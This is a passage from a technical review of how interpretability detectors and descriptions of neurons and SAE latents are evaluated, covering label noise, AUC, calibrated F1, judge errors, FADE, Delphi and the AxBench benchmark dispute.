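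The best threshold is more robust to label noise for accuracy than for F1, although accuracy is a weak measure for rare features. In *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016) studied noise in which each example has its own probability of a wrong label. They assumed that this probability is always below one half and is the same whether the example is truly positive or negative. Under these assumptions, the best threshold for accuracy stays at a probability of one half, but any other threshold has to shift by an amount that depends on the noise. This affects F1 because, under Lipton and colleagues' rule, its best threshold is one half only if the detector can reach an F1 of 1.

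### AUC under noise

AUC needs no threshold, and under simple noise it has another advantage. Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, proved that

measured AUC = (1 − a − b) × true AUC + (a + b)/2,

where a is the share of marked tokens that are truly negative and b is the share of unmarked tokens that are truly positive. These differ from α and β, which are shares of the true negatives and true positives. With 99 false marks out of 189, a is 0.52. With 10 missed French tokens among 9,811 unmarked ones, b is 0.001.

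A perfect detector's AUC therefore drops from 1 to 0.74. AUC measures how often a detector ranks a random marked token above a random unmarked one. In about 48% of such pairs, the marked token really is French and the unmarked one isn't, so a perfect detector ranks them correctly. In almost all the other pairs, neither token is French, so the detector gets half of them right by chance.

Under the formula, label errors move every AUC towards 0.5 by the same proportion. A detector with a true AUC of 0.90 would score 0.69, still below the perfect detector's 0.74. With enough data, the order of methods stays the same even if nobody knows the error rates. But the differences between methods shrink by more than half, so a benchmark needs more labels to detect them.

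Menon and colleagues found the same relationship for balanced error, the average of a detector's false positive rate and its false negative rate. Researchers can optimise balanced error, but not F1, on noisy labels without knowing anything about the noise. Menon and colleagues also give strong evidence that balanced error is essentially the only measure of yes-or-no decisions with this property.

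The property that protects AUC and balanced error from label errors also limits their use, because neither changes much when a detector makes false detections of a rare feature. A detector that finds all 100 French tokens and makes 99 false detections has a balanced error of 0.5%, but its F1 is only 0.67. F1 reflects the false detections, but it is just as sensitive to a small percentage of false labels.

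The guarantee for AUC also has conditions. A detector that copies the annotator's errors gets a measured AUC of 1, as it does for F1. Annotators also tend to make more errors on hard cases, which breaks the assumption of constant rates. In 2016, Menon and colleagues extended part of the result to a broad class of such noise, proving that a method that comes close to the highest possible AUC on the noisy labels also comes close to it on the true ones. That is reassuring for training a detector, but it doesn't guarantee that a benchmark will rank two mediocre detectors correctly.

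### Calibrated F1

To make F1 comparable across features with different prevalence, *Master your Metrics with Calibration* (2019) proposes fixing a reference prevalence, π₀, and calculating the F1 that the detector would have at that prevalence. The method multiplies the number of false positives by

w = π(1 − π₀) / [π₀(1 − π)],

and leaves the other counts alone:

calibrated F1 = 2TP / (2TP + w × FP + FN).

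The French detector made 90 correct and 70 wrong detections. Adjusting to a reference prevalence of 10% makes the 70 false positives count as about six, while adjusting to 0.1% makes them count as about 706. The resulting F1 scores, 0.92 and 0.20, are the same as those from running the detector on texts with those shares of French.

Calibration does not correct label errors. A perfect detector scored against the annotator with α = 1% and β = 10% still has a measured recall of 0.48, so its calibrated F1 stays below 0.65 at every reference prevalence. A low reference prevalence can also increase the effect of label errors on F1. If the annotator misses 10% of French tokens and adds no false labels, a perfect detector has an ordinary F1 of 0.95. Calibrating to a prevalence of 0.1% lowers this to 0.66, because each missed label now counts as about nine false positives.

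#### Thresholds that are too high or too low

The reference prevalence also affects which threshold looks best. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) simulated this by drawing a detector's scores from two bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for negatives and 2 for positives. With equal numbers of each, the natural threshold is 1, halfway between the centres. They called detectors with lower thresholds hyperactive and those with higher thresholds hypoactive, then calculated calibrated F1 for a range of reference prevalences.

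The scores for three thresholds follow directly from the two curves.

| Reference prevalence | Threshold 0 (too low) | Threshold 1 | Threshold 2 (too high) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| 10% | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| 1% | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.27 |

The high threshold has the lowest score at a reference prevalence of 50% and the highest, by a wide margin, at 1%, because a low reference prevalence penalises false positives heavily. Jørgensen and Hansen likewise say that low values penalise hyperactive detectors and reward hypoactive ones.

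They wanted this effect for a practical task, matching SAE latents in Gemma 2 9B with topics. Their labels were the tags that people had put on their own posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. A latent counted as detecting a topic if it fired on more than a certain share of the tokens in a post. They tried shares from 5% to 95% and kept the one with the best calibrated F1. They chose a reference prevalence of 0.1% after some tuning by hand.

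Jørgensen and Hansen suspect that this worked because people often omit tags that apply but rarely add ones that don't. Someone who asks about applying for a PhD and briefly mentions Europe may not add the tag "Europe", but few people would tag a baseball post "Formula 1". If a latent for Europe fires on the PhD post, the correct detection counts as a false positive. A higher threshold avoids this because a passing mention makes the latent fire on only a few tokens.

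The choice makes sense for finding latents that track a post's main topic, but the resulting score would underestimate how well a latent detects every mention of Europe. Jørgensen and Hansen also tuned the setting by how well the matched latents could steer the model's writing towards a topic, so their experiment doesn't show that a low reference prevalence gives more accurate F1 scores.

The benefit of calibration is uncertain even for their own task. Ordinary F1 did poorly at first but appeared to do well in a later run. They think it improved because they required each tag to appear on at least 50 posts instead of 20. Their simulation supports such a minimum, since calibrated F1 varied wildly with only a few dozen positives.

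### Correcting for known error rates

If researchers know α and β, they can try to undo the damage. Suppose a share p of a detector's firings is truly positive. The annotator marks 1 − β of these and α of the rest, so

measured precision = (1 − β)p + α(1 − p).

Solving for p gives

true precision = (measured precision − α) / (1 − α − β).

Menon and colleagues prove this relationship for the probability that a single example is positive, and it also holds for any group of tokens with the same error rates. Applied to all tokens, it gives the prevalence:

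true prevalence = (share of tokens marked − α) / (1 − α − β).

The French detector has a measured precision of 0.511, and the annotator marks 1.89% of tokens. Correcting for label errors gives a precision of (0.511 − 0.01)/0.89 ≈ 0.56 and a prevalence of (0.0189 − 0.01)/0.89 = 1%. Recall is the corrected precision times the firing rate, divided by the corrected prevalence, which gives 0.90. All three match the true values.

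#### Small mistakes in α

The correction is much less reliable when the error rates are estimates. Suppose researchers testing the perfect detector believe that α is 1.2% when it is really 1%. The detector's corrected precision is still 1, but the corrected prevalence is (0.0189 − 0.012)/0.888, or 0.78%. Because the detector fires on 1% of the tokens, its corrected recall is 1.29, which is impossible.

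An error in the other direction would be harder to notice. If researchers believe that α is 0.8%, corrected recall is 0.82, which is plausible for a good but flawed detector. The prevalence estimate is the most sensitive to errors in α because it is the difference between two small numbers, and it would be negative if α were estimated above 1.89%. Precision is much less sensitive to these errors as long as it is well above α.

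To estimate α to within 0.2 percentage points with 95% confidence, researchers would need correct labels for about 9,500 true negatives, almost as many as the text contains. With 1,000 labels, the margin of error would be about 0.6 points, and corrected recall could be anywhere from 0.60 to 3.05. Researchers could instead estimate α from the votes of several annotators, but shared errors can distort that estimate badly.

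The same problem affects the choice of threshold. In their 2015 paper, Menon and colleagues suggest rewriting the true score in terms of the noisy measurements and choosing the threshold that maximises the result. In the three-band example, this method correctly selects the top band if researchers know α exactly or take it to be 1.2%. If they take it to be 0.8%, the corrected F1 is 0.62 for the top band and 0.64 for the top and middle bands together, so they choose the wrong threshold.

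#### A correction that depends on the estimator

In *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, Inoshita (2026) examined how much of a classifier's error on GoEmotions, a collection of texts labelled for emotion, was unavoidable because people disagree about the emotion. Each text had only about three annotators, so Inoshita had little data for separating real ambiguity from careless labelling.

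The estimated share of unavoidable error ranged from 0.38 to 1.03, depending on the statistical method and the treatment of noise. A share above 1 is impossible. Correcting for annotator noise lowered the estimate with one method and raised it with two others. Inoshita therefore claims only that at least about 33% of the classifier's error was unavoidable, which holds under the most cautious combination of methods.

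A feature benchmark could likewise report the range of corrected scores across all plausible values of α and β. For rare features, that range may be too wide to rank the methods.

### Rescoring fixed predictions

Researchers can avoid the formulas by correcting the labels and rescoring the same predictions. Any change in the scores must then come from the labels. Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) did this in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, for a task in which a system decides which sense a word has in a sentence, such as whether "bank" means a riverside or an institution. The possible senses come from WordNet, a large database of English word meanings.

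They scored each system's predictions on 4,861 words against three sets of labels: the original benchmark's, a corrected set from 2022, and their own further correction. Every system gives one answer per word, so accuracy equals F1 computed over all answers combined.

| System | Original labels | 2022 correction | 2026 correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 85.4% | 91.8% | 95.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 85.6% | 91.9% | 95.2% |
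| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.2% | 92.1% | 94.9% |
| ConSeC | 81.8% | 84.2% | 84.9% |
| SANDWiCH | 86.6% | 86.1% | 85.2% |

ConSeC and SANDWiCH are specialised systems trained for this task. SANDWiCH leads GPT-5.5 by 1.2 points on the original labels but trails it by 10.4 points on the latest labels, although neither system's answers have changed.

Label errors unrelated to the systems' mistakes would have lowered the scores without reversing the ranking. The reversal suggests that SANDWiCH agreed with the wrong labels more often than the language models did. It may have learned similar mistakes from its training data, as a probe can. Philippov and colleagues offer some support for this explanation. They had language models relabel a standard training corpus, then retrained three older systems on it, including ConSeC. The systems gained several points on test sets that had not been relabelled.

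Their corrections to the benchmark may also have favoured the language models. Checking every word would have cost too much, so they chose 363 words for which at least six of eight versions of GPT-5.5 disagreed with the 2022 label. Three professional lexicographers independently chose a sense for each word, without knowing which sense the earlier label or any model had chosen. A sense chosen by at least two lexicographers became the new label. This process changed 211 labels and removed 56 words that had no majority or no suitable answer.

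One of their corrections was to the label for "study" in the sentence "The study focuses on a microbe found on Earth." The old label was the activity of investigating. All three lexicographers chose the written document, because the study is referred to as "the report" in the next sentence.

Because of this selection, a label could change only where GPT-5.5 disagreed with it, so errors that GPT-5.5 shared with the 2022 labels remained. Philippov and colleagues acknowledge that this gives language models an advantage, but they point out that other models gained too. Claude Fable 5, which came out after they had selected the words, gained 3.3 points from the final correction, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 2.8. This rules out a benefit unique to GPT-5.5, but not one that language models share. The selection can't explain the original reversal, because GPT-5.5 was already 5.7 points ahead of SANDWiCH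 on the 2022 labels.

Some of the change in scores comes from the label definition. The lexicographers often disagreed on the selected words, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.54, partly because WordNet draws very fine distinctions, such as separate senses of "however" for concession and for contrast. Philippov and colleagues merged closely related senses and scored the same answers again. GPT-5.5 then scored 94.7% on the original labels and 98.7% on the latest ones, while SANDWiCH scored 94.9% and 93.4%. The order still reversed, but the final gap was 5.3 points instead of 10.4.

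## Scoring descriptions when the judge also makes mistakes

Researchers can record where a neuron or latent fires by running the model on a text, so they use those activations as the ground truth when they test a description such as "French text". A language model judge uses the description to predict where the neuron or latent fires, and the researchers score the description by how well the predictions match the recorded activations. But the judge can misread a text, just as an annotator can, so a low score doesn't prove that the description is wrong.

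### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced simulation scoring for the neurons of GPT-2 XL. It has three steps:

1. GPT-4 reads texts on which the neuron fires strongly and writes a description.
2. GPT-4 then reads only the description and a set of texts, and predicts the neuron's activation at every token.
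3. The researchers compute the correlation between the predicted and real activations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relationship.

In July 2024, the research group EleutherAI put the cost of predicting a number for every token at $4,700 per million latents, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. It proposed two simpler tests, detection and fuzzing, which cost about $125 per million. Both are now part of its open-source library, Delphi.

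For detection, researchers collect 50 texts on which the latent fires, spread evenly from its weakest to its strongest activations, and 20 random texts on which it doesn't fire. The judge reads the description with five of these texts at a time and picks the ones it predicts will activate the latent. The score is balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of firing texts the judge picks and the share of non-firing texts it leaves out, so random guessing scores about 0.5.

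Fuzzing tests whether the description identifies the right tokens. The latent fires somewhere in each of the 70 texts. In 50 texts, the highlighted tokens are the ones on which it fires, and in the other 20 they are random other tokens. The judge decides whether the highlighting is correct. For a latent that fires on French words, the judge should accept "We bought bread at the boulangerie" with "boulangerie" highlighted and reject it with "bought" highlighted. In EleutherAI's tests, judges were very poor at recognising the wrongly highlighted texts, possibly because the task was too hard. A judge that accepts every text scores 0.5, however good the description.

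### Three causes of a low score

Suppose the description "French text" gets a detection score of 0.75 because the judge rejects all the non-firing texts but accepts only half of the firing ones. The latent may have no single meaning, firing on French in half of the firing texts and on tax forms in the rest. The description may be too narrow, because the latent detects Romance languages and half of the firing texts are in Spanish. Or the latent and the description may both be fine, and the judge may have missed short French phrases in half of the firing texts.

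Comparing judges can expose the last of these problems. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), which covers simulation, detection and fuzzing, found that larger judges achieve higher scores on average with the same descriptions. Since the latents and descriptions stay the same, part of the gap must come from the smaller judges' own mistakes.

A high score can be misleading too. EleutherAI gives the example of a latent that fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". A judge given the description "the word 'stop'" accepts every firing text and rejects nearly all the random ones, because few contain "stop". The description is too broad, but its detection score is close to 1. The description "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow, and scores only 0.75 if half the firing texts contain "won't".

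*Semantic Regexes* (2025) points out the opposite bias in tests where a language model writes new texts from the description. Every text written for "'stop' after 'don't'" should activate the latent, but many written for "the word 'stop'" will not.

### Huang and colleagues' test of GPT-4's descriptions

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, checked the descriptions of 300 GPT-2 XL neurons for both kinds of error. All the descriptions had simulation scores of at least 0.8. GPT-3.5 wrote sentences containing words or phrases that fit each description, and the researchers recorded whether the neuron fired. They also searched a large body of text for tokens on which the neuron fired, and had GPT-3.5 decide whether those tokens fit the description. They checked the sentences by hand, found more than 95% valid, and removed the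 wrong and ambiguous ones, so the judge's mistakes can't explain much of the result.

The neurons fired on only 64% of the sentences that fit their descriptions, and the descriptions covered only 50% of the sentences on which the neurons fired. Mean F1 was 0.56. Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero as firing, so a stricter threshold might have given a different figure. F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with the simulation score, but that comparison included only neurons with scores above 0.8, and the correlation could be higher across all neurons.

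Simulation scoring missed these errors because it used only ten texts per neuron, five with the strongest activations and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that fires only on "2000" but is described as "years 2000 and 2001". If one text in a thousand contains "2001", five random texts will include it about 0.5% of the time. The description will almost always get a perfect score, even though half of it is wrong.

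They also swapped neurons' activations between prompts to test whether the model used the neurons as described. For most concepts, neurons chosen by their descriptions affected the output no more than randomly chosen ones.

Some descriptions were too vague to test fairly. More than 30% of the full set contained the phrase "related to". Another description read "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods". If a judge predicts firing on question marks, whether it has applied this description correctly depends on what "specifically" means. Huang and colleagues suggest replacing ordinary language with a more precise formal language.

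### Which measures register a description that is too broad or too narrow

The label-corruption tests by Oikarinen and colleagues apply to this problem. They delete half of a concept's labels to imitate a description that is too narrow, and double the number of labels to imitate one that is too broad. A measure passes if its score drops noticeably for more than 90% of neurons after each change, both in real networks and in simulations of ideal neurons.

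| Measure | Neurons with a drop, labels deleted | Neurons with a drop, labels added |
|---|---|---|
| Recall (share of firings that the description covers) | 98.7% | 0% |
| Precision (share of predicted firings that occur) | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% |
| Correlation, uniform sample | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| Correlation, top-and-random sample | 87.8% | 60.3% |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% |
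| Area under the precision–recall curve | 95.6% | 99.5% |
| Intersection over union | 93.6% | 99.8% |

F1, correlation on a uniform sample and the last three measures in the table all passed. Intersection over union is the number of inputs with both a label and a firing, divided by the number with either. It always ranks descriptions in the same order as F1.

As with accuracy, most failures come from rare features. If 10 false labels are added to 10 correct ones among 10,000 inputs, correlation falls from 1 to 0.71, but balanced accuracy falls only to 0.9995. That change is smaller than the 0.001 that Oikarinen and colleagues required. However, if researchers calculate correlation on 25 strongly firing inputs and 25 random ones, the random half will contain a false label in only about one in 40 samples.

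Detection uses balanced accuracy, and the original simulation scores used top-and-random samples, so both are likely to miss descriptions that are too broad. Oikarinen and colleagues got almost the same results when they replaced the random extra labels with real broader categories, so the problem isn't limited to artificial labels. In a separate test on neurons with known concepts, correlation was better than the other measures at ranking correct descriptions above incorrect ones, scoring 0.88 out of 1. Its score dropped to 0.66 with top-and-random sampling.

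Switching to F1 would catch more overly broad descriptions. But for latents that rarely fire, the judge's false predictions would lower the score as sharply as false labels do.

### FADE: four scores instead of one

Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, tried to identify why a unit and its description don't match by measuring four things separately.

| Score | Procedure | What a high score means |
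|---|---|---|
| Clarity | The judge writes texts from the description | These texts activate the unit more than random texts do |
| Responsiveness | The judge rates existing texts for the concept | Texts with the concept activate the unit more than texts without it |
| Purity | Same ratings as for responsiveness | The strongest activations occur only on texts with the concept |
| Faithfulness | Researchers change the unit's activation while the model writes | The concept appears in more of the model's output |

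The researchers calculate clarity and responsiveness as |2 × AUC − 1|. Because of the absolute value, a unit also scores highly if its activation reliably drops when the concept is present, so the Arabic neuron with an AUC of 0.094 would score 0.81. Purity is average precision, one way to calculate the area under the precision–recall curve. The judge rates each text as containing the concept clearly, partially or not at all, and the researchers discard the partial cases.

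Different combinations of scores suggest different faults. One latent responds to the expression "under someone's belt", but its description is just "belt". Texts about belts hardly activate it, so clarity is low. Responsiveness and purity are still high because the description is close to the right concept. Another latent's description captures its main concept, but its purity is low, which Puri and colleagues interpret as a sign that the latent has several meanings.

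GPT-4o mini was the judge for most tests, which used 1,000 randomly chosen units from one layer of each model. In Llama 3.1 8B, many neurons had high simulation scores but low purity. The 10% with the highest simulation scores did only slightly better than the full sample on clarity and responsiveness, and worse on purity.

Their results for Gemma 2 2B show how much depends on who writes the descriptions.

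| Units | Source of descriptions | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | Puri and colleagues | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| SAE, about 16,000 latents | Puri and colleagues | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| SAE, about 16,000 latents | Neuronpedia | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| SAE, about 65,000 latents | Puri and colleagues | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.66 |

Latents had higher purity than neurons but lower clarity, perhaps because a latent with a more specific meaning needs a more precise description. The larger SAE scored lower on all three measures, which Puri and colleagues attribute to its finer division of concepts.

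For the smaller SAE, replacing Neuronpedia's descriptions raised purity from 0.60 to 0.69. The SAE was the same, so purity depends on the description as well as the latent. A low value may mean that the latent has several meanings or that the description gives the wrong meaning. The improvement may also partly reflect tuning, since Puri and colleagues used FADE to refine the prompt that produced their descriptions.

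FADE doesn't separate the judge's errors from the other two causes either. Puri and colleagues compared several judges with GPT-4o, whose own ratings aren't known to be correct. GPT-4o mini agreed with GPT-4o on 93% of the texts that GPT-4o rated as lacking the concept and 79% of those it rated as clearly containing the concept. Llama 3.3 70B agreed on 89% and 93%, so changing the judge would change the balance between false and missed labels. GPT-4o mini disagreed on about 16,000 of the texts that GPT-4o rated as lacking the concept, compared with about 19,700 texts that GPT-4o rated as clear examples. Discarding partial ratings removes some of these errors, but not texts that the judge wrongly rates as clear examples.

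### Testing a unit with several descriptions or none

If a unit has several meanings, a single description will miss some of its firing. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues, 2025) therefore divided each unit's strongly activating texts into five groups of similar texts and had a language model describe each group. For neurons in GPT-2 XL, the best of the five descriptions had an average AUC of 0.85 and all five together averaged 0.65, compared with 0.64 for the single descriptions from 2023. The best-of-five result fits the idea that these neurons have several meanings, but picking the best of five would raise the score anyway, especially as each description was scored on only ten generated texts. For SAE latents in a Gemma model, even the best of the five averaged 0.54, below the 0.62 for Neuronpedia's single descriptions.

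Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, removed the description. They showed a person or a language model five short texts, four of which activate a latent, and asked which was the intruder. Paulo and Belrose did the task themselves for 105 latents from a small model and averaged 64%, compared with 20% for guessing. They scored above 80% on a third of the latents and below 30% on one in seven. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results had a correlation of 0.83 with theirs.

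The intruder test measures whether a latent's firings have something recognisable in common, but not whether the latent fires every time that thing appears. The latent that responds to some apostrophes but not others could pass easily. The test is still a check on description scores. Human accuracy at finding intruders correlated at 0.77 with fuzzing scores but only 0.48 with detection scores. Squaring these correlations gives the shared variance, which is 59% for fuzzing and 23% for detection. A low detection score is therefore weak evidence that the latent itself is unclear.

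### Experts, an agent and Delphi

In 2026, Parkhamchuk and Payne compared three ways of describing SAE latents in Gemma 2 2B. Delphi showed a language model texts that activated the latent and asked for a description. An agent, a language model with tools, could also examine weaker activations, test its own sentences, amplify the latent, check its score and revise. Interpretability researchers wrote a third set by hand, using Neuronpedia to test prompts and amplify latents. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote both automated sets and was also the judge.

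They had built the agent because they considered 19 of Delphi's first 50 descriptions faulty. Seven described the limits of the pattern badly, seven described the input when the latent seemed to be about the model's next word, two were factually wrong, and three were unclear or too long. They then scored all three methods on 27 latents.

| Descriptions | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average |
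|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% |
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% |

The experts averaged 67.6% across three scores, compared with 82% for the agent and 84% for Delphi. In their summary, Parkhamchuk and Payne give the experts 58%, which is only the detection score and makes the gap to the agent look like 24 points instead of 14. The experts had the best score on only one of the 27 latents.

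#### Do the latents set a ceiling?

Parkhamchuk and Payne consider the result weak evidence that the quality of the latents limits the scores, because many have no meaning that fits in one sentence. The best score for each latent averaged 91.6% for latents whose activation fell mostly on a single token and 76.7% for those whose activation was spread most widely. The agent's and Delphi's scores also had a correlation of 0.81.

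This is reasonable evidence that some latents are harder to describe than others, but it doesn't explain why the experts did worse on the same latents. If unclear latents explained the experts' lower scores, the experts should have trailed Delphi least on the clearest latents. Instead, they trailed by 19.5 points on the latents with the most concentrated activation and by 16.7 points on those with the most scattered, though each group had only five latents. The automated methods could still be improved on too, since a simple script that tried several strategies and kept the highest-scoring description beat both automated methods.

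In one example, the judge probably misapplied a longer but usable description. Delphi's description, "The phrase 'so far'", had a detection score of 97.5%. The experts' description covered "so" or "thus" in "so far" and "thus far", and "to" in "to date", and scored 59%. Every sentence that fits Delphi's description also fits the experts', so if the judge had applied both correctly, the experts' could have scored lower only because of non-firing sentences with "thus far" or "to date". If firing and non-firing sentences counted equally, about three quarters of the non-firing ones would have to contain those phrases to explain the gap, which seems unlikely.

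#### Does the judge favour machine-written descriptions?

Claude Haiku 4.5 may be better at using descriptions it wrote itself. In one run, the agent rephrased a description 45 times in pursuit of a 2% improvement, without investigating the latent further. The embedding scores also fit this explanation. An embedding model measures the similarity between a description and the texts, so no judge has to follow the description, and the experts trailed by only 1.6 points on this measure. However, the agent and Delphi tied on it, so it may be insensitive to differences between descriptions.

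A judge's preference for machine-written prose can't raise these scores directly, because the judge predicts firing and doesn't grade the writing. A description can score higher only by making those predictions more accurate. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, the announcement of the 2023 project, also reported evidence against a general bias towards machine-written text: GPT-4's descriptions were still worse than people's, even though GPT-4 was also the judge in simulation scoring.

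The experts also tried to cover weak activations, exceptions and effects on the model's output, which doesn't necessarily raise a detection score. They described one latent as anticipating a next word related to applications. That description scored 55%, while Delphi's description of the input scored 85.5%. To use the experts' description, the judge would have to guess what Gemma was about to write. Parkhamchuk and Payne estimate that about 15% of the latents they examined are of this kind. EleutherAI had already warned in 2024 that such latents need tests of their effect on the output, and that people don't always write descriptions with detection and fuzzing in mind.

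The experts' low scores therefore seem to come mainly from a mismatch between their descriptions and what the judge could use, which could happen even if the judge has no preference for machine-written text. Rewriting the experts' descriptions in Delphi's style without changing their content would test how much the wording matters. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) uses a similar design, with three paraphrases of each description and the same judge throughout. Having people apply both sets of descriptions to the same texts would show whether the experts' descriptions are also hard for people to use or only for Claude Haiku 4.5.

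## Labels from text written to order: AxBench and the dispute over its result

Researchers can ask a language model to write some texts that contain a concept and others that don't, rather than label existing text. They label each text according to the request, so nobody has to read the texts to label them. This method yields as many positive examples for a rare concept as for a common one. But a label can be wrong, because the model may not have written what the researchers asked for.

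Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) used such labels in *AxBench* to compare SAEs with other methods at detecting a concept in a text and at steering, which means changing a model's activations so that it writes about the concept. They concluded that SAEs were not competitive at either task. Replies have focused on how AxBench paired latents with concepts.

### From a description to labelled texts

AxBench takes its concepts from Neuronpedia's descriptions of latents in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini wrote most of these descriptions. Wu and colleagues sampled 500 for each of four layers, two in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B. They range from fairly specific, such as "references to rental services and associated equipment", to vague, such as "statements about the nature and condition of entities".

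GPT-4o mini assigns each concept to a genre (text, code or mathematics). The benchmark then collects three kinds of example:

- Positives: GPT-4o mini answers an instruction from the concept's genre and works the concept into its answer. The prompt tells it to avoid copying words from the description if possible, and to include the concept even if the answer stops making complete sense.
- Negatives: Gemma answers instructions from all three genres, with no mention of the concept in its prompt. To save money, all the concepts share these answers.
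- Hard negatives: GPT-4o mini lists words related to the concept, finds an unrelated meaning for each, and writes an answer that uses the word in that other sense. For a concept about roots in mathematics, this could be an answer about the roots of a tree. Hard negatives appear only in the test set.

Each concept has 144 training texts, half of them positive, and about 72 test texts. The training texts cost less than a cent per concept.

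### Detection results

Every detector gives each token a score, and AxBench combines these into one score per text. Wu and colleagues define the combined score as the highest token score, but say in their results section that they took the average. The difference could matter for a latent that fires strongly on a single word, because averaging dilutes its response over the whole text.

AxBench compares several kinds of detector. DiffMean subtracts the average activation on negatives from the average on positives and uses the result as a direction. ReFT-r1, the paper's own method, learns one direction for both detection and steering. GPT-4o mini reads the text and rates the concept's presence from 0 to 2. A bag-of-words classifier uses only word counts. The SAE detector is the latent whose description supplied the concept, while a variant called SAE-A uses the latent with the highest AUC on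 the training texts.

The AUC figures below are averages over all four layers. The F1 figures are for layer 10 of Gemma 2 2B, at the threshold that gave the best F1.

| Detector | AUC | F1, half the texts positive | F1, about 1% positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffMean | 0.942 | 0.918 | 0.711 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.908 | 0.675 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.934 | 0.739 |
| GPT-4o mini's ratings | 0.929 | 0.854 | 0.444 |
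| SAE-A (latent chosen with labels) | 0.917 | not reported | not reported |
| Bag of words | 0.914 | 0.881 | 0.529 |
| SAE (latent chosen by description) | 0.695 | 0.765 | 0.281 |

The SAE's F1 of 0.765 is less impressive than it looks, because a detector that fires on every text scores 0.67 when half the texts are positive. On layer 20 of the 9B model, the SAE scored only 0.702. Adding 3,600 negatives removes this high baseline and exposes the SAE's weakness, although it lowers every other method's score too.

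### What the request doesn't guarantee

GPT-4o mini may leave the concept out of a positive example, especially when the prompt discourages the obvious words. The concept is more likely to turn up in a negative by chance. For example, most writing contains statements about the nature and condition of entities, so many of the shared negatives must contain that concept. A detector that correctly detects the concept could not separate those negatives from the positives.

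Accidental mentions matter most in the test with 3,600 extra negatives, which has only about 36 positives. If 1% of the extra texts contained the concept, a perfect detector would fire on 36 texts that the benchmark counts as negative, and its F1 would drop to 0.67. Part of the fall in the last column may therefore come from labelling errors.

The positives also differ from the negatives in ways unrelated to the concept. GPT-4o mini wrote all the positives in the training set and Gemma wrote all the negatives, so a detector can learn to recognise the writer. It can also learn the genre, because the positives for a mathematical concept all answer mathematics questions, while 85% of the ordinary negatives answer something else. Hard negatives make recognising the writer less useful during testing, because GPT-4o mini wrote those too. Still, the bag-of-words classifier reached an AUC of 0.914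 from vocabulary alone, which Wu and colleagues attribute to statistical biases in text written by language models. A high AUC on AxBench is therefore weak evidence that a detector has found something Gemma represents.

Genre may also distort the steering scores. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) reports that these scores differ significantly between text, code and mathematics. It suggests this is because the training instructions for mathematical concepts come from a set of mathematics problems, while steering is tested with general instructions.

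Concepts are probably more conspicuous in these texts than in ordinary writing. An answer about private schools that has to mention equipment rental will usually do so obviously, and a detector that succeeds on it may still miss a passing reference in a news story. The artificial setting could also lower a good detector's score, because a latent that responds to rental services in their usual context might not fire on a forced mention in an unrelated answer.

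Finally, the labels apply to whole texts. A training text averages about 120 tokens, so if the concept takes up ten of them, the other 110 are labelled positive for something they don't contain. AxBench trains its probe on these labels, counting every token of a positive text as positive. As with labels for whole sentences, the test can't distinguish a detector for the word "dog" from one for texts about dogs.

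#### Checks on the labels

Wu and colleagues relied mainly on automatic checks. When GPT-4o mini generates another meaning for a word, the pipeline uses a further prompt to check whether that meaning overlaps at all with the concept, and keeps only meanings that don't. The bag-of-words classifier tests how well vocabulary alone predicts the label, and the extra negatives test whether the ranking of methods holds when positives are rare. They don't describe any human check of whether the finished texts match their labels.

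GPT-4o mini's ratings provide a partial check on the labels, since they come from reading the texts. Their AUC was 0.929. Under Menon and colleagues' formula for random label errors, perfect ratings would score about the same if 9% of the positives lacked the concept and 5% of the negatives contained it. Nearly perfect labels and mediocre ratings could also produce this score. Only an independent reading of a sample of the texts would distinguish these explanations, and it would take little work.

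### When the description is wrong

A more basic problem with AxBench's treatment of SAEs is that it assumes each latent's description is right. Puri and colleagues' "under someone's belt" latent is described as "belt", so AxBench would request texts about belts. The latent would not activate on most of them, and the SAE would get a low score. A probe would be unaffected, because it would learn to detect belts from the training texts.

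Wu and colleagues acknowledge that Neuronpedia's descriptions often focus on individual tokens and miss more abstract concepts, and that these limits at least partly explain the SAEs' poor results.

SAE-A uses the same SAEs and test texts but chooses the latent differently, which raises the average AUC from 0.695 to 0.917 and closes 90% of the gap to DiffMean. Searching through thousands of latents doesn't directly inflate this figure, because AxBench chooses the latent on the training texts and scores it on the test texts.

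The result rules out the simplest reading of the original score, that these SAEs have no latent able to tell the texts apart. It does not show that bad descriptions caused 90% of the gap, because a description can be accurate for a latent that detects only part of a concept, as happens when SAEs split an attribute among many latents. SAE-A can also use the same shortcuts as a probe, for instance by selecting a latent that tracks the genre.

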